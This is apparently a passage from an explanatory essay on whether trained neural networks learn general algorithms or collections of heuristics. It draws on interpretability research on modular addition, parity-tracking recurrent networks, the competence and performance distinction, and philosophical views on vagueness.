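Later research disputed which procedure these networks learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some add angles, as in the Clock procedure, while others use a different procedure they call Pizza. A Pizza network places the two numbers on a circle and finds the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards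 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8, so that line identifies the sum.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers are close to the centre and hard to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the whole network got every pair right. More circles help because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

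A single Pizza circle in this network acts as a heuristic, because it favours the right answer without determining it. Yet the formula for its scores is

|cos(πk(a − b) / 59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59),

and a network that computed this without any error would need only one circle, because the correct answer always has the highest score. Its lead over the next answer is just very small, at 0.0057 when the two numbers are equal and 0.00015 when they are nearly opposite. The same formula is therefore a general algorithm if the arithmetic is precise enough and a heuristic if it isn't.

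Zhong and colleagues found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock across networks trained with increasingly flexible attention. They also thought hybrids were possible, with some circles using Pizza and others Clock. Many networks fitted neither description, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, thirteen numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into factors like this, so the networks use approximate groups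 instead. Each neuron responds to answers that are close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves only the correct answer.

In most of the networks they tested, McCracken and colleagues could replace every first-layer neuron with a simple wave without reducing accuracy. The number of frequencies a network learned usually grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. One type of network instead learned every possible frequency, about half the modulus in number, and the researchers don't know why. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which has the same two lead researchers, compares hundreds of circuits and also concludes that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm.

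Much of this dispute is about how coarse a description should be. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently. At that level of description, the two can be one algorithm, even though a single Pizza circle, unlike a single Clock circle, has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

The standard example of a general algorithm inside a network is the one for modular addition. If McCracken and colleagues are right, it consists of partial rules that each only narrow down the answer, as in a bag of heuristics. One formula generates all of these rules, with only the frequency and starting point changing, whereas nobody has found such a formula for the 3,200 arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B. The example would rule out a boundary between "one procedure" and "many partial rules", though networks can still differ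 in how uniform their rules are.

Rocha and colleagues propose a stricter boundary that requires exact structure, which would probably exclude these networks as well. The simplest version of Pizza replaces cos(2t) with |cos t| − |sin t|, which is off by up to 0.17, and trained networks use a more complicated approximation. But a fixed modulus allows only finitely many inputs, and a network is right on all of them if its approximation never changes which answer has the highest score.

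### Streams of any length

Exact structure matters more when the domain has no limit. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* studies recurrent networks that track whether a stream contains an odd or even number of ones. They read one symbol at a time and update their internal state in the same way at each step. The most closely studied network had 100 units and was trained on every stream of up to 10 symbols.

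The researchers recorded the network's internal state after each stream and drew a diagram showing how each new symbol moved it from one state to another. Early in training the diagram was a growing tree with a separate state for each stream, so every extra symbol doubled the number of states. States then began to merge. The streams 00 and 11, for example, both contain an even number of ones, so both have the same right answers whatever symbols follow. Once every new symbol led to an existing state, the diagram was finite and the network could continue indefinitely. Errors on streams of different lengths disappeared at the same time, and tests on streams of up to 10,000 symbols found no failures.

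Training changes similar states together, so if one state already produces the right answers, moving a nearby state closer to it tends to correct that state's answers too. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states were supposed to give the same answers from then on. The network kept more states than it needed, but a standard method for removing duplicates reduced the diagram to two states, one for odd and one for even.

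Merging required enough training data and small enough initial weights. As the researchers varied these settings, accuracy on streams of 100 symbols changed abruptly from chance (50%) to 100%. They conclude that networks can learn algorithms this way, but "not consistently". The evidence from transformers is less clear. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not, and earlier research had found that transformers do not determine parity correctly for every stream length.

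This is the best evidence for a boundary, because no finite tree of separate cases can cover streams of every length. But the boundary is sharp partly because of the size of the domain. A network might merge most of its states but have a 1% chance, at each symbol, of leaving the merged part and guessing from then on. It would be right on 95% of streams of 10 symbols, 68% of streams of 100 and almost exactly 50% of streams of 1,000, which is no better than chance.

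The graded claim, that networks differ by degrees, can therefore hold on any finite part of an unlimited domain even if there is a sharp boundary on the whole domain. But a low error on short streams isn't evidence that a network is close to working at every length. The claim that a network works at every length depends on the diagram, since tests can only cover finite lengths. It also depends on merged states being identical, because even a tiny difference might grow over a long enough stream.

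### Procedures that run out of resources

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1, and many give an error message instead. Most people would still say that such a calculator adds, because it follows a correct procedure until it runs out of digits. Someone who believes in a sharp boundary between algorithms and heuristics could say the same of some networks, and argue that judging them by error rate wrongly groups them with programs whose procedure is mistaken.

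The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and its actual use *performance*, which is affected by limited memory and attention. English grammar allows "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", but most people lose track of it. For Chomsky, this is a failure of performance and is not evidence against their knowledge of English. The notion of a network's learned competence is broader than his, since it includes what the network can actually do.

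The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis help to identify the source of a failure. As McCracken and colleagues summarize them, the levels are what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realized. The calculator adds by working through columns, on a chip with room for eight digits, and it fails because the chip runs out of room. The short-carry adder fails because of how it carries, which is a fault in its method. The levels don't settle every case. McCracken and colleagues place their unifying algorithm at the level of the problem, although it describes how networks find the answer.

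Two programs with identical outputs can differ in this respect. The short-carry adder could be a flat list of cases or a loop that looks k columns to the right, with k set to 1. Both versions have the same error rate under every input distribution D. But changing k to 19 makes the loop correct on all twenty-digit sums, while the list would have to grow into a full table to do the same. The current programs' error rate does not reflect this difference, so a graded account has to include what happens when a program gets more resources.

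It also has to say what counts as a resource. Otherwise someone could call a lookup table a perfect adder that is short of memory, and every program would become general with enough extra memory. A reasonable restriction is that the extra resource must not contain the answers. Extra digits in a calculator are blank, whereas every new entry in a table contains the answer to a sum. Changing k from 1 to 19 adds very little information. But the amount of information added is a matter of degree, so this restriction doesn't produce a sharp boundary either. Calling the error message a failure also assumes that the calculator is meant to compute addition, and not a function like quus that stops at eight digits.

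A trained network's pattern of errors is weak evidence of their cause. Errors that increase with input length suggest a lack of resources, but the short-carry adder's errors also increase with length. Comparing inputs of the same length is more informative. If a program handles 451 + 341 but not 457 + 346, it can't be failing for lack of room for digits.

Researchers can also replace a network's calculation with an ideal version of the proposed procedure. When Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's output scores with a sum of the five waves, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The network's departures from the procedure had been noise, as one would expect if it ran the algorithm imperfectly. The loss was already tiny, so the replacement increased certainty without adding correct answers. But in GPT-J, formulas based on the helix preserved only about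 three quarters of the important neurons' performance. The formulas therefore left out something useful, so GPT-J's procedure can't be just the helix plus noise.

Other mechanisms can also override a correct procedure. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on language models that judge logical arguments. The researchers found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits. Nanda and colleagues' network was similar before the cleanup phase, when its general circuit had formed but memorized material still interfered with its answers to unseen pairs.

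These cases support using Chomsky's distinction to describe networks, and they count against any version of the continuum claim that relies on outputs alone. A version based on measuring internal mechanisms is still tenable, as long as the resources and sources of interference held fixed are specified.

### Borderline cases

A distinction can be real even if the cases form a continuum. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, though no exact number of hairs separates them. Someone who believes in a boundary between algorithms and heuristics can therefore accept every intermediate network found so far and still maintain that the two are different.

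A program that adds any two whole numbers below 1,000 column by column can be turned into a lookup table by replacing the calculation with a stored answer for one pair at a time. After a million replacements, the table is complete. The program has given the right answer throughout, and no single replacement seems to have turned the algorithm into a table.

Philosophers disagree about such series. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact cut-off, but that nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine developed an approach on which a statement about a borderline case is true only if it stays true wherever one might reasonably draw the line. For a program with half a million stored answers, "it is an algorithm or it isn't" would then be true, although neither "it is an algorithm" nor "it isn't" would be. On either view, the existence of intermediate cases doesn't refute the distinction.

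A defender of the graded claim doesn't need to refute the argument from vagueness. The share of pairs that the program adds by columns falls from 100% to 0% over the series, so the measure clearly distinguishes the two ends. The defender rejects the demand to classify the program in the middle. Once someone knows that it calculates half its answers and looks up the rest, choosing a label adds no information about how it works. The argument from vagueness refutes only a stronger version of the claim, on which the words "algorithm" and "heuristic" mark no real difference even at the extremes.

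The halfway program is also an unusually simple borderline case, because each of its answers comes entirely from one mechanism. In a Pizza network, several circles contribute to every answer, so calling the network "50% algorithm" could mean either that a rule handles half the inputs or that it supplies half the support for each answer.

Beckmann and Queloz propose more than two categories. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each building on the one before:

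- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. One Claude model has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts through facts, such as Michael Jordan's being a basketball player. It can also follow changes, as OthelloGPT does when it tracks the board.
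- *Principled understanding* connects facts through a rule that generates them, as in the network that learned modular addition.

The tiers classify what a network connects, not how widely a procedure applies. *Induction heads*, for example, are parts of a circuit that completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit finds what followed the first "Michael" and predicts "Jordan". It works just as well on random sequences, so it is a highly general copying procedure. Beckmann and Queloz still place it below principled understanding because it doesn't connect facts through an underlying principle.

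The tiers also don't require a network to use a single mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz treat the five frequencies in modular addition as an early example of the parallel mechanisms they consider normal in language models. They argue that people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind at once, but that a language model has no such limit. Their example of principled understanding also combines several imprecise calculations, so describing it only as an algorithm or only as a collection of partial rules would be incomplete.
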